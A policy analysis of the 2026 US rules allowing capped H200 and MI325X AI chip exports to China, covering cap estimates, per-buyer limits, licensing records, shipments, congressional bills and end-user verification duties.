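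The regulation compares exports with US shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", which it identifies by their TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and power consumption. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP but different memory, so they have separate caps, and US sales of Blackwell chips don't raise either cap. For a single model, counting chips and counting TPP give the same answer. The unit would matter only if an exporter could combine different models, which ArentFox Schiff's summary might suggest by referring to the TPP of "AI commodities" in general. Every B200 sold in the United States would then allow one more H200 to go to China, because half of a B200's TPP is slightly more than the TPP of an H200.

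The base period runs from the model's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the license application. For the H200, it covers all US sales since 2024. Because the sales count is cumulative, the cap stops growing when American buyers move to newer chips, but it cannot shrink.

A cap based on recent sales would have been far tighter. If BIS had used only the fourth quarter of 2025, when Nvidia sold 23,000 Hopper chips outside China, the limit would have been under 12,000 even if all of them had been H200s sold to American customers. The same figures cast doubt on IAPS's forecast that the cap would at first grow by 150,000 chips a quarter, which IAPS based on production in 2024, before buyers switched to Blackwell. CNAS and the Institute for Progress both expected little further growth, which fits the sales data better.

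The regulation counts the total "exported to China or Macau" without limiting it to the applicant's own exports, which most naturally means that all sellers of a model share one cap. A server maker applying to export H200s would need Nvidia's figures to know how much of the cap was left, and BIS did not explain how the server maker would get them.

Chips can also count toward the cap before they reach the mainland, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If those chips left the United States under the new policy, they had already used up most of the cap.

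### How many chips the cap allows

Nvidia doesn't publish H200 sales, so every estimate of the cap rests on assumptions. CNAS started with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. CNAS assumed that two million of these were H200s, which only went into commercial use in the second quarter of 2024. AMD's MI325X sales added computing power equal to another 97,000 H200s.

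CNAS then estimated how many of these chips were in the United States. Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers put 74.4 percent of the world's computing power there in early 2025, and 11.5 percent in other countries apart from China. The US share outside China was therefore about 85 percent. The rest is arithmetic:

(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 ≈ 1,780,000 H200-equivalents in the United States

1,780,000 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000 H200-equivalents for China

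IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* refers to the 1.78 million US sales as a "little under two million". It describes them as last year's sales, but the CNAS figure covers all sales since launch, as the regulation requires. Other estimates differ mainly in how they derive US sales from world sales. The table covers only the H200.

| Estimate | H200s sold | Share in the United States | Cap |
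|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2.0 million worldwide | 85% | 850,000 |
| Institute for Progress | About 2.1 million worldwide | 75% | 787,500 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | About 2 million in the United States | All | About 1 million |
| CNAS method with half the sales | 1.0 million worldwide | 85% | 425,000 |

The H200's share of Hopper sales is the least certain number because it is based on the launch date, not sales records. Since the cap is a fixed percentage of US sales, any error in the sales estimate changes the cap by the same proportion. If total US sales of the H200 and MI325X were 890,000 H200-equivalents, half of what CNAS assumed, China could buy 445,000.

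The total could also be higher because weaker chips such as the H100 qualify under the performance ceiling. CNAS calculated that exports of all eligible models combined could reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents. It considered this unlikely because the tariff covers only the H200 and MI325X, so the government would collect nothing on the others.

### What that would add to Chinese computing power

CNAS compared the cap with two forecasts of how many chips China could make in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, with a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limiting production. Bloomberg expected 600,000 of them, plus 100,000 of a newer model, the 910D.

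CNAS used TPP to convert these into H200-equivalents. The 910C has a TPP of 12,032, according to the Reuters explainer *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, so it counts as about 0.76 of an H200. CNAS assumed the 910D would match the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200. The SemiAnalysis forecast then comes to about 228,000 H200-equivalents and the Bloomberg forecast to about 556,000, for an average of roughly 390,000.

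Importing 890,000 chips would give China about 1.28 million H200-equivalents of new computing power in 2026 instead of 390,000, an increase of nearly 230 percent. The increase depends on the production forecast, and would be about 390 percent with SemiAnalysis's figures and 160 percent with Bloomberg's. With the halved cap of 445,000 chips and average production, it would be about 114 percent.

The IAPS brief gives an increase of "over 250 percent" relative to China's projected 2026 baseline. For 890,000 chips, this implies a baseline of at most about 356,000 H200-equivalents, close to CNAS's figure for one year's production. The percentage should therefore be read as an increase over one year's production rather than over all the AI computing power in China, which also includes chips from earlier years and would give a lower percentage.

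In its earlier memo, IAPS concluded that 900,000 H200s would equal about two years of Chinese production. It used an Institute for Progress estimate that China could make between 227,400 and 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year. The H200s would equal about four years of production at the low end of that range and about one and a half at the high end.

All these comparisons probably understate the gain for running trained models, because TPP ignores memory and the H200 has 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C.

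The production forecasts date from around the start of 2026. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips were cornering the Chinese market. This is weak evidence of higher output, because Beijing was restricting H200 imports at the time, and domestic chips can gain market share simply because there are fewer foreign ones. For the capped exports to do no more than double China's new computing power, Chinese companies would have had to produce the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, or about 1.17 million 910Cs, which is 60 percent more than even Bloomberg forecast for Huawei.

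China's gain in 2026 was much smaller than the cap allowed. AsiaOne reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping them to China. The estimates describe what the policy permits and could still deliver if both governments and Nvidia wanted sales to resume.

### The case for limited sales

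Supporters hope that Chinese developers who work on American chips will build their software around them and keep buying them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) recounts that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". But Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, and its import restrictions in 2026 support his view.

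Those restrictions also lend some support to the argument that H200s would take customers from Huawei and slow its growth, since Chinese officials would have less reason to keep the chips out if they posed no threat to domestic chipmakers. But imports only displace Chinese chips if Huawei has trouble selling what it makes. If a memory shortage is limiting its production, as SemiAnalysis believed, Huawei can sell every chip it makes, and each H200 is an extra chip for China. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* likewise argues that exports would increase China's total supply and probably do little to slow its efforts to become self-sufficient. The displacement argument would be stronger if Chinese factories overcame the memory shortage and had to compete for buyers.

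At $27,000 each, 850,000 H200s would bring in about $23 billion before the tariff. For chips already in stock, most of this would be extra income, since few other customers wanted them. But to make new H200s, Nvidia would have to give up sales of more advanced products, which it can already sell as fast as TSMC makes them. Trump also said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing, but the H200 is made in Taiwan, so the benefit to American manufacturing is indirect at best.

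### The case against

The main objection to the cap is the amount of computing power it allows. According to CNAS, 890,000 H200s would have about twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data center and slightly less than OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would bring DeepSeek's computing power level with that of xAI's Colossus 2 data center as of March 2026. It also estimated that 100,000 could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month.

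These comparisons assume that a single company gets a large share of the chips. Licenses spread them among several buyers, so no one developer would have 890,000. The cap also matters less over time. CNAS notes that US computing power has been roughly tripling each year, and that the American lead would widen if exports stayed fixed. After two years at that rate, 890,000 chips would be a ninth as large relative to the US total. CNAS concludes that this would reduce the harm but not eliminate it, because Chinese developers would still have far more computing power than they would without the sales.

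Supporters can also point out that Chinese companies have other ways to get American computing power. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. If so, withholding H200s denies these companies less computing power than one would expect from the production figures. That argument weakens as the United States closes these routes, which it tried to do with the remote access rule in November 2026.

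The rule bars military users from the chips, including through remote access, but critics doubt that American officials could detect a violation inside China. Chinese civilian firms also do military work. CNAS cites a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations that won multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. IAPS points to dozens of military tenders for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Tencent, one of the companies approved to buy H200s, is on the US Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies.

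The best reply is that a ban on H200s would not keep AI from the Chinese military either, because many military uses need only a small fraction of the chips under discussion, and Huawei can supply those. This is persuasive for modest tasks such as running an existing model, but less so for training the most capable models, because large numbers of good chips matter most there and the Chinese military can adopt whatever civilian companies produce.

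Critics also worry about what the formula would allow for newer chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that applying the 50 percent limit to Nvidia's GB300 in 2027 could permit exports of 2.5 million chips, raising the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000 percent compared with domestic chips alone. The current ceiling excludes Blackwell chips such as the GB300, so BIS would have to amend the rule first. No statute prevented such a change when the rule came out, although Congress was considering several limits. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would require 30 days' notice to Congress before BIS could license advanced AI chips for China.

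## Limits for each buyer, and what was licensed and shipped

The 50 percent cap limits China's total purchases of older chips, but it would let one company take most of them. In December 2025, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That order would have used more than half of the 850,000 that CNAS estimated the cap would allow. Applications for Alibaba and its subsidiaries came to 948,950 chips, according to Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026), which is more than CNAS's estimate for the whole country.

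### The 75,000-chip limit

A limit per buyer is meant to keep any one developer from acquiring enough chips to train a leading AI model. The total cap alone would not prevent this, because it is far above 280,000 H200s, the number IAPS calculated DeepSeek would need to match one of the largest American data centers.

In March 2026, US officials were considering limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). AMD's MI325 chips would have counted toward the same limit, so a company with 50,000 H200s could have bought only 25,000 chips from AMD. The January rule has no limit per buyer, so BIS would have to apply one through individual license decisions. By May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* described 75,000 as the limit for each approved buyer.

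A company that bought its limit of 75,000 H200s would get chips with a combined TPP of about 1.19 billion, one and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a middle-tier country for three years. Twelve such buyers would be enough to reach CNAS's estimate of the total cap, so that cap would restrict sales beyond the per-buyer limit only if there were more than twelve buyers.

The limit counts chips rather than TPP, so it is looser for companies that buy from AMD. 75,000 MI325Xs have the same total TPP as about 99,000 H200s.

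### What BIS approved

For most of 2026, nobody outside the government could check whether BIS was applying this limit. Then, on November 19, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing records for the H200 and MI325X and announced the publication in a press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

The records run from December 2025 to May 11, 2026. In that time, companies asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 in 21 licenses. Of the approved chips, 579,868 were Nvidia's and 300,000 were AMD's. According to Forkast, BIS cleared three more buyers in July: the server maker Maginfra and a unit of the telecoms company ZTE for H200s, and a subsidiary of the software company Kingsoft for AMD chips.

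BIS therefore approved about one in four of the chips requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But the ratio is weak evidence of careful review. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to request more than they need, and a ceiling of 75,000 cuts a request for 948,950 chips by 92 percent even if no one examines the buyer. BIS also did not necessarily refuse the other 2.56 million chips, because a license can cover fewer chips than the applicant wanted and some applications may still have been pending in May.

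Critics paid more attention to who the buyers were. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. All four are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, though being listed does not in itself bar a company from buying American chips. Inquisitr notes that some of the buyers joined the list after BIS had cleared their licenses. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. He spoke of chips "sent to China", but the records show only approvals.

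### Counting by corporate group

The committee's records don't fit the limit as Bloomberg first described it. Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, each received approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips, and each company's subsidiaries received approval for another 75,000 from AMD. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, has two licenses for a total of 99,780 chips.

| Corporate group | Chips approved by May 11, 2026 | Amount above a shared limit of 75,000 |
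|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 99,780 | 24,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None |
| BYD | 4,000 | None |

If BIS had held these groups to one limit covering both makers' chips, it would have approved 174,780 fewer chips, a fifth of the total. The difference is larger in computing power. Half of the 150,000 chips approved for Tencent are MI325Xs, which are more powerful than H200s, so Tencent's chips have the computing power of about 174,000 H200s, 2.3 times that of a buyer approved for 75,000 H200s.

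The approvals to ByteDance and Tencent have two likely explanations. Officials may have dropped the idea of a shared limit and given each chipmaker's products a separate one. The totals give this some support. The Next Web calculated that ten buyers with 75,000 chips each could receive at most 750,000. BIS approved more than that overall, but the 579,868 Nvidia chips are well under that maximum. Alternatively, BIS may have treated the subsidiaries as separate buyers. The totals alone can't show which explanation is right, because the amounts would be the same either way.

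The second explanation would be more serious, because a group could then split its order among subsidiaries. If ten subsidiaries each ordered 75,000 chips, every license would stay within the limit, but one developer would end up with most of the national cap. Separate limits for each chipmaker are also a weakness, but they could at most double a group's allowance, because only two companies make the chips in these records.

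A limit per buyer therefore works only if officials add up all the chips going to the same ultimate parent, whichever subsidiary orders them and whichever company makes them. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent in the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, and its headquarters test for Chinese companies also depends on the parent, so it already knows how to write such a rule. Officials would still need one running total for each group across all the sellers' licenses. BIS is in the best position to keep it, since Nvidia can't see what AMD has sold to Tencent.

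### The approvals and the 50 percent cap

The same records allow a rough test of the total cap, which limits exports of each model relative to US sales of that model. Approvals for 579,868 H200s require US shipments of about 1.16 million H200s, and the 300,000 MI325Xs require US shipments of 600,000.

Neither company publishes these numbers. BIS should have them because, according to ArentFox Schiff, applicants must state how many units of the product went to the United States for use there. Outsiders must rely on estimates, and those derived from CNAS's figures are very different for the two chips.

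| | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|
| Chips approved by May 11, 2026 | 579,868 | 300,000 |
| US shipments needed to allow this | 1.16 million | 600,000 |
| US shipments implied by CNAS | 1.7 million | About 62,000 |
| Cap implied by CNAS | 850,000 | About 31,000 |

The H200 approvals are probably within the cap. They are about two-thirds of the limit implied by CNAS's figures, and they are also below the Institute for Progress's lower estimate of 787,500. Assuming that 85 percent of H200 sales went to American customers, the approvals would exceed the cap only if Nvidia had sold fewer than about 1.36 million H200s worldwide. That is possible, since CNAS's figure of two million is partly a guess from the launch date, but that figure would have to be much too high.

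The AMD approvals are much harder to reconcile with the cap. CNAS estimated worldwide sales of the MI325X at about 73,000 chips, equivalent to 97,000 H200s. If 85 percent of those were sold in the United States, the cap would be about 31,000 chips, and BIS approved nearly ten times as many. The approvals would comply only if CNAS's estimate were too low by roughly the same factor.

BIS may have read its own rule more loosely. If it had pooled the H200 and MI325X, the approvals would total about 976,000 H200-equivalents, about 10 percent above CNAS's combined cap of 890,000. They would fit comfortably only if BIS had also counted US sales of the H100 and other eligible models, which CNAS thought could raise the cap to 2.3 million. The regulation's wording doesn't support that reading.

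Alternatively, BIS may have approved more AMD chips than could be exported and left the cap to be enforced at shipment. The rule counts chips "exported", not chips licensed, and an applicant can promise to file its certificates before export instead of attaching them to the application. If BIS did leave enforcement to shipment, it has not yet broken the cap, but buyers can infer very little from the approved quantity about how many chips they can get. The US shipment figures in AMD's applications would show which explanation is right.

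### From approval to delivery

Very few of the approved chips reached their buyers in the first half of 2026. On February 24, more than two months after Trump said he would allow the sales, a senior Commerce Department enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). At that stage, US review and licensing caused at least part of the delay. Nvidia later said they had taken more than half a year.

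By May, that explanation no longer applied to the companies BIS had cleared. About ten Chinese firms had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any, and BIS's May 11 summary lists the licenses as "approved, not shipped". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, traveled to Beijing with Trump that month, partly to get the Chinese government to accept deliveries that Washington had already approved, The Next Web reported.

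Deliveries of H200s had started by July 14, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" and that the number shipped was "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld. In August the chips were entering China under import licenses that the Chinese authorities granted case by case. A Chinese company now needed permission from both governments, and Beijing's was harder to get.

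Sales then rose. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products to China, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At the reported price of $27,000 per chip, that would be about 89,000 H200s, or 15 percent of the Nvidia chips BIS had approved by May. The real number could differ somewhat, because the price is approximate and some of the revenue may have come from other Hopper products. The estimate is roughly in line with the reports that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

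On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia could resume shipments fairly quickly. BIS licenses usually last four years, so most of the approved quantity is still available unless BIS has set a shorter term or revokes the licenses.

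### Why Beijing's limits mattered more

Chinese buyers stayed far below the American limits in 2026. A company with 10,000 H200s has used 13 percent of a 75,000-chip allowance, and sales of about 89,000 chips are roughly a tenth of the total cap. Something other than these limits held sales down, and from May until the autumn it was most likely the Chinese government.

A shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, enough to fill every order BIS had approved by May. Weak demand is also unlikely, since the applications for Alibaba and Tencent alone covered well over a million chips. US conditions such as laboratory testing and the 25 percent payment could have slowed the first shipments, but companies had months to arrange these after BIS approved the sales.

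Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, attributed the low sales to Beijing, which he said had not authorized imports. The reported stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong also suggests that Beijing was holding up sales. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so moving those chips to a data center in Shanghai depended mainly on the mainland authorities.

However, that stock is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own account. The company described its H200 shipments as "limited". At the reported price, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the licensed sales Nvidia recorded for the quarter. Nvidia may not have booked chips in storage as sales, or the reported number may be too high.

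Beijing held back purchases mainly to build a domestic chip industry. Its restrictions and the American cap both reduced the number of H200s in China, but the Chinese government can lift its restrictions whenever it decides its companies need the chips. The low sales of 2026 are therefore poor evidence that the American limits are tight. If Beijing had allowed unlimited imports in May, Chinese companies could have bought nearly ten times as many H200-class chips under existing licenses as they appear to have received by late October, judging by Nvidia's revenue.

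After Nvidia's announcement in November, neither government's quota was the immediate constraint, because the main seller had withdrawn.

### What Congress can see

The Export Control Reform Act generally keeps license applications confidential. An application gives the customer, quantity and intended use, which competitors would like to know. Companies might also tell BIS less if they expected it to publish their answers. But secrecy makes a quota hard to check. BIS had promised to publish running totals for each country under the Diffusion Rule, but it made no such promise for H200-class chips.

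Congress has better access to licensing information than the public. The Commerce Department must provide it when the chair or the senior minority member of the relevant committee asks, according to the Office of Rep. Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. This covers applications, approvals, license conditions and the evidence behind a decision. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren used this power to request the H200 records. In July, Kessler said his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

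Members who receive such a list normally can't publish it unless withholding the information would be against the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee relied on this exception when it voted to release the records in November. Politics strongly influenced the timing, as lawmakers were calling for a tougher line on chip sales. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, called the release the most detailed in the history of the act.

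The disclosure came six months after the last approval it covered. It let outsiders see that some groups had received more than 75,000 chips and that the AMD approvals appeared to exceed the cap, but by then Congress could only object to decisions BIS had already made.

### Bills on congressional review

The AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify Congress and then wait before BIS licenses chip sales, as the administration does for large arms sales. Mast introduced it in December 2025, shortly after Trump announced the H200 policy. Lawmakers would have 30 days to review a license for any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Under that threshold, all 21 licenses in the released records would have gone to Congress first.

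Under the Senate version, as Forkast describes it, Congress could pass a joint resolution during those 30 days to block the license. The president could veto the resolution, and would have good reason to if his administration wanted to approve the sale. Opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him. The notice may have more effect than the vote, because BIS would have to justify the buyer and the quantity while it could still change them. The notice period would also add a month to a process that Nvidia already considers slow.

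Besides providing for review, the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would have banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). Because the ban would be set by statute, BIS could not allow those sales while it lasted by raising the performance ceiling in its own rule.

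Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill 42 to 2 despite a prominent opponent in the White House. The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Mast drafted an amendment for the House version in June. In July, Senator Jim Banks got the act into the Senate version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

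The act's chances improved after Huang's resignation. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act and two other bills on chip exports in the defense package. Supporters needed no further approval from congressional leaders, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). By then the Blackwell ban was to last at least 18 months.

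Negotiators released the final text of the defense bill, which included all three measures, on December 8, and the House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of December 9, both chambers still had to vote on it.

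## What sellers and buyers must find out about end users

Before a seller can ship H200-class chips to China, it has to tell BIS who will buy, receive and use them. The January 2026 rule also requires information about people the seller may never deal with, such as customers who rent the chips from a Chinese cloud company. Much of the information the seller collects comes from companies that want the sale to go through.

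| Information | Who supplies it | Who can check it | Who gains if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchaser, consignee and end user | The purchaser and any distributors, through the seller | BIS, sometimes with a pre-license check | A buyer acting for someone else |
| Matches with US lists | The seller, from the names it has | BIS and the other reviewing departments | A listed company using another name |
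| Warning signs | The seller, from its own dealings and public records | BIS, usually only if it investigates | The buyer, and the seller, which keeps the sale |
| The data center's checks on its customers | The ultimate consignee | BIS on paper, but only an inspection would show the practice | A data center that wants to rent to anyone |
| Remote users | The consignee, or another party that knows them | BIS can screen the names but can't see who logs in | An undisclosed user, and the data center that collects the rent |
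| Promises about rental and model weights | The company that rents out the chips | Hardly anyone outside that company | A barred user who gets the finished model without the chips |
| The complete filing | The applicant | BIS and the other reviewing departments | The applicant, which gets its license |

### Purchaser, consignee and end user

A seller can learn a fair amount about its direct customer from company registers, bank details and past orders, but it relies on that customer for information about anyone further down the chain.

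A seller's ordinary books reveal little about where its products go, as Nvidia's accounts show. In fiscal 2025 the company billed $23.7 billion, 18 percent of its revenue, to customers in Singapore, but less than 2 percent of its shipments went there, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026), an opinion article that draws on Nvidia's filings. Two percent of revenue was about $2.6 billion, so customers had at least $21 billion of products billed to Singapore and sent elsewhere.

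Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralize invoicing and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". A multinational company may legitimately pay its bills in one city and run its data centers in another, but a smuggler's order would look the same in the accounts.

Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which is closer to the export rules because BIS's headquarters test also depends on where a company is based. However, the customer in the accounts may be a server maker or distributor, and Nvidia acknowledges in its latest annual report that "the end customer and shipping location may be different". Companies write annual reports for investors, so Nvidia's sales files may well contain delivery addresses and end-user statements that the accounts leave out, though those records still depend on customers telling the truth.

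### Screening against US lists

The seller then compares the names with US government lists. For H200-class chips, the applicant must confirm that no party to the sale is on the Entity List or under certain Treasury sanctions. It must also confirm that the chips are not for weapons of mass destruction or for military or military-intelligence uses or users. Parties barred on these grounds cannot be given remote access to the chips either.

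Checking a name takes minutes because the government offers a free tool that searches several departments' lists. The military condition takes more work. BIS's definition of a military end user includes the armed forces and any organization whose activities are intended to support military uses, even if it is not on a list, so the seller has to find out what the customer does. A Chinese cloud company with thousands of civilian customers and one army contract is hard to classify, and the applicant who has to classify it has an interest in making the sale.

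Screening also does little against a newly created firm. A company on a restricted-party list can have someone register a business with no history, and a search for that business will find nothing.

### Warning signs

BIS expects sellers to look for red flags, meaning facts that suggest a buyer isn't what it claims to be. Its general list for all exports includes a customer who declines routine installation and a freight forwarder that is named as the final destination.

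On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance specific to AI chips. It told sellers to be wary of a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, has little or no online presence, or won't say who will use the chips or where its parent company is based. Another warning sign is a data center that can't show it has the electricity, cooling and space to run what it is ordering.

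The electricity check is especially useful. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of these servers need about 10 megawatts before cooling. If the declared data center has a 2-megawatt connection, most of the order must be going somewhere else. A seller can ask to see the power contract, which is harder to fake than a signed statement about end use.

The October 2022 sign is much less precise. BIS introduced its first AI chip controls that month, so a firm that started buying afterwards may exist to evade them. But much of the AI industry has grown up since then, so many honest data center operators would also fit this description.

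When a sale raises a red flag, the seller must ask questions and get a satisfactory explanation before going ahead. If it can't get one, it must hold off or take the matter to BIS. The seller decides how much inquiry is enough, and it risks losing the order if it asks too much.

### The data center's own customers

A cloud company that buys chips rents them to its own customers. The applicant must obtain a description of the ultimate consignee's "know your customer" procedures and submit it to BIS. These are the checks the data center makes to keep military users and listed parties from renting the chips.

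The introduction to the rule is stricter than the regulation. In the introduction, BIS wrote that the consignee "will employ rigorous" procedures, and the summary refers to a recipient that "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures". The regulation requires only a description of the customer checks and the site's physical security. It sets no minimum standard, such as verifying identity documents or establishing who owns a corporate customer. Officials can still refuse an application if the procedures look weak, but applicants can't tell in advance what would be good enough.

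The applicant must also list the intended remote users that are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Country Group D:5 covers more places, including Myanmar and Nicaragua.

Disclosing a user does not disqualify it. A Chinese start-up can rent licensed H200s if the data center discloses it as a user and the start-up is not a military user or a listed party. Case-by-case review is available only for chips going to China and Macau, so most remote users will be Chinese, and a large cloud company would have to name nearly everyone it expects to rent the chips.

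Such a list would be very useful to BIS, but cloud customers change every day. The rule asks for "intended" users and does not require updates, although BIS could make updates a license condition. Without updates, a list that was accurate in March could be badly out of date by June. A company can also stay off the list by renting through a reseller, such as one in Singapore with no Chinese parent, because the data center may know only the reseller.

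The duties of data centers outside China, which BIS expanded in November 2026, come under a separate rule.

### Promises about model weights

Keeping chips from the Chinese military achieves less if someone else can train a model on them and give the military that model. The rule therefore adds conditions for consignees and end users that rent out computing power.

The applicant must verify that such a company will not transfer model weights trained on the chips without BIS's authorization, or to any end user not disclosed in the license. Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other hardware. The company must also not give military users or listed parties remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips.

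These conditions could restrict the publication of model weights. Several leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, publish weights for anyone to download. If publishing counts as a transfer, Alibaba could not publish the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s, because it can't disclose every future user to BIS. The condition would not apply to a developer that trained on its own H200s and rented none of them out.

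The limit on remote access is just as hard to apply to public chatbots. A researcher at a military institute can open an account as a private individual, and the company may never find out about the military connection. BIS did not explain how either condition applies in these cases.

Nobody outside the company can easily check these promises, because weights are computer files and copying them leaves no customs record. The regulation also allows the applicant to verify the promises "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", so a seller could meet its duty to verify by asking the company that made the promises whether it will keep them.

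### Filing with BIS

The applicant submits all this through BIS's online licensing system. BIS expected 100 extra applications a year and estimated that they would take 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. That estimate almost certainly doesn't include the time needed to identify a cloud company's customers.

A more serious weakness is that applicants can file their certificates after applying, so officials could approve a license before they know who the remote users are or what procedures the data center follows. BIS would get the information before the chips left the United States and could still revoke the license, but by then the Defense and State Departments might have finished their reviews.

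### What counts as knowledge

If some of the information was false and the chips have reached a barred user, whether the seller broke the law depends partly on what it knew.

Some violations don't require knowledge. BIS can fine a company that ships H200s to Shanghai without a license, even if the company honestly misread the rules. But if a seller lawfully ships servers to a distributor in Malaysia and the distributor sends them on to China, the seller's liability generally depends on what it knew, because the regulations forbid anyone to sell or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

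Under the regulations, knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A seller that told its staff not to ask about a customer's parent company could not defend itself by saying it didn't know who the parent was.

BIS does not give a percentage for "high probability", and the probability of diversion can be different for a seller's sales in general than for one particular sale. If a seller has 100 distributors, two of which divert chips, and nothing distinguishes those two from the rest, the probability for each distributor is 2 percent, and the seller doesn't know that any given distributor is diverting. If one distributor then orders 1,000 servers for a building that can power 200, the probability for that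 distributor is far higher, and the seller can't rely on the average.

Nvidia's public position on whether its chips are being diverted has changed. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Caro recounts. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman 2026). Nvidia can no longer claim to be unaware of the problem, but his testimony doesn't prove that the company knew about any particular diversion.

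In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the senators he believed Nvidia had never supplied controlled chips to a buyer "it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so. He also said he had not believed this of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials are investigating. But the legal standard covers more than belief, so a company that saw strong signs of diversion and chose not to follow them up could have had knowledge in the legal sense without believing that the buyer was diverting chips or would do so. Huang's statement does not address that possibility.

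A seller that has done its checks can still plausibly say it didn't know that a distributor had a hidden Chinese owner, or that a data center resold its servers a year after delivery. That claim is much harder to make if the seller's own files show that the customer refused to name the end user. Exporters must keep their records for five years, so investigators can check them.

### Penalties

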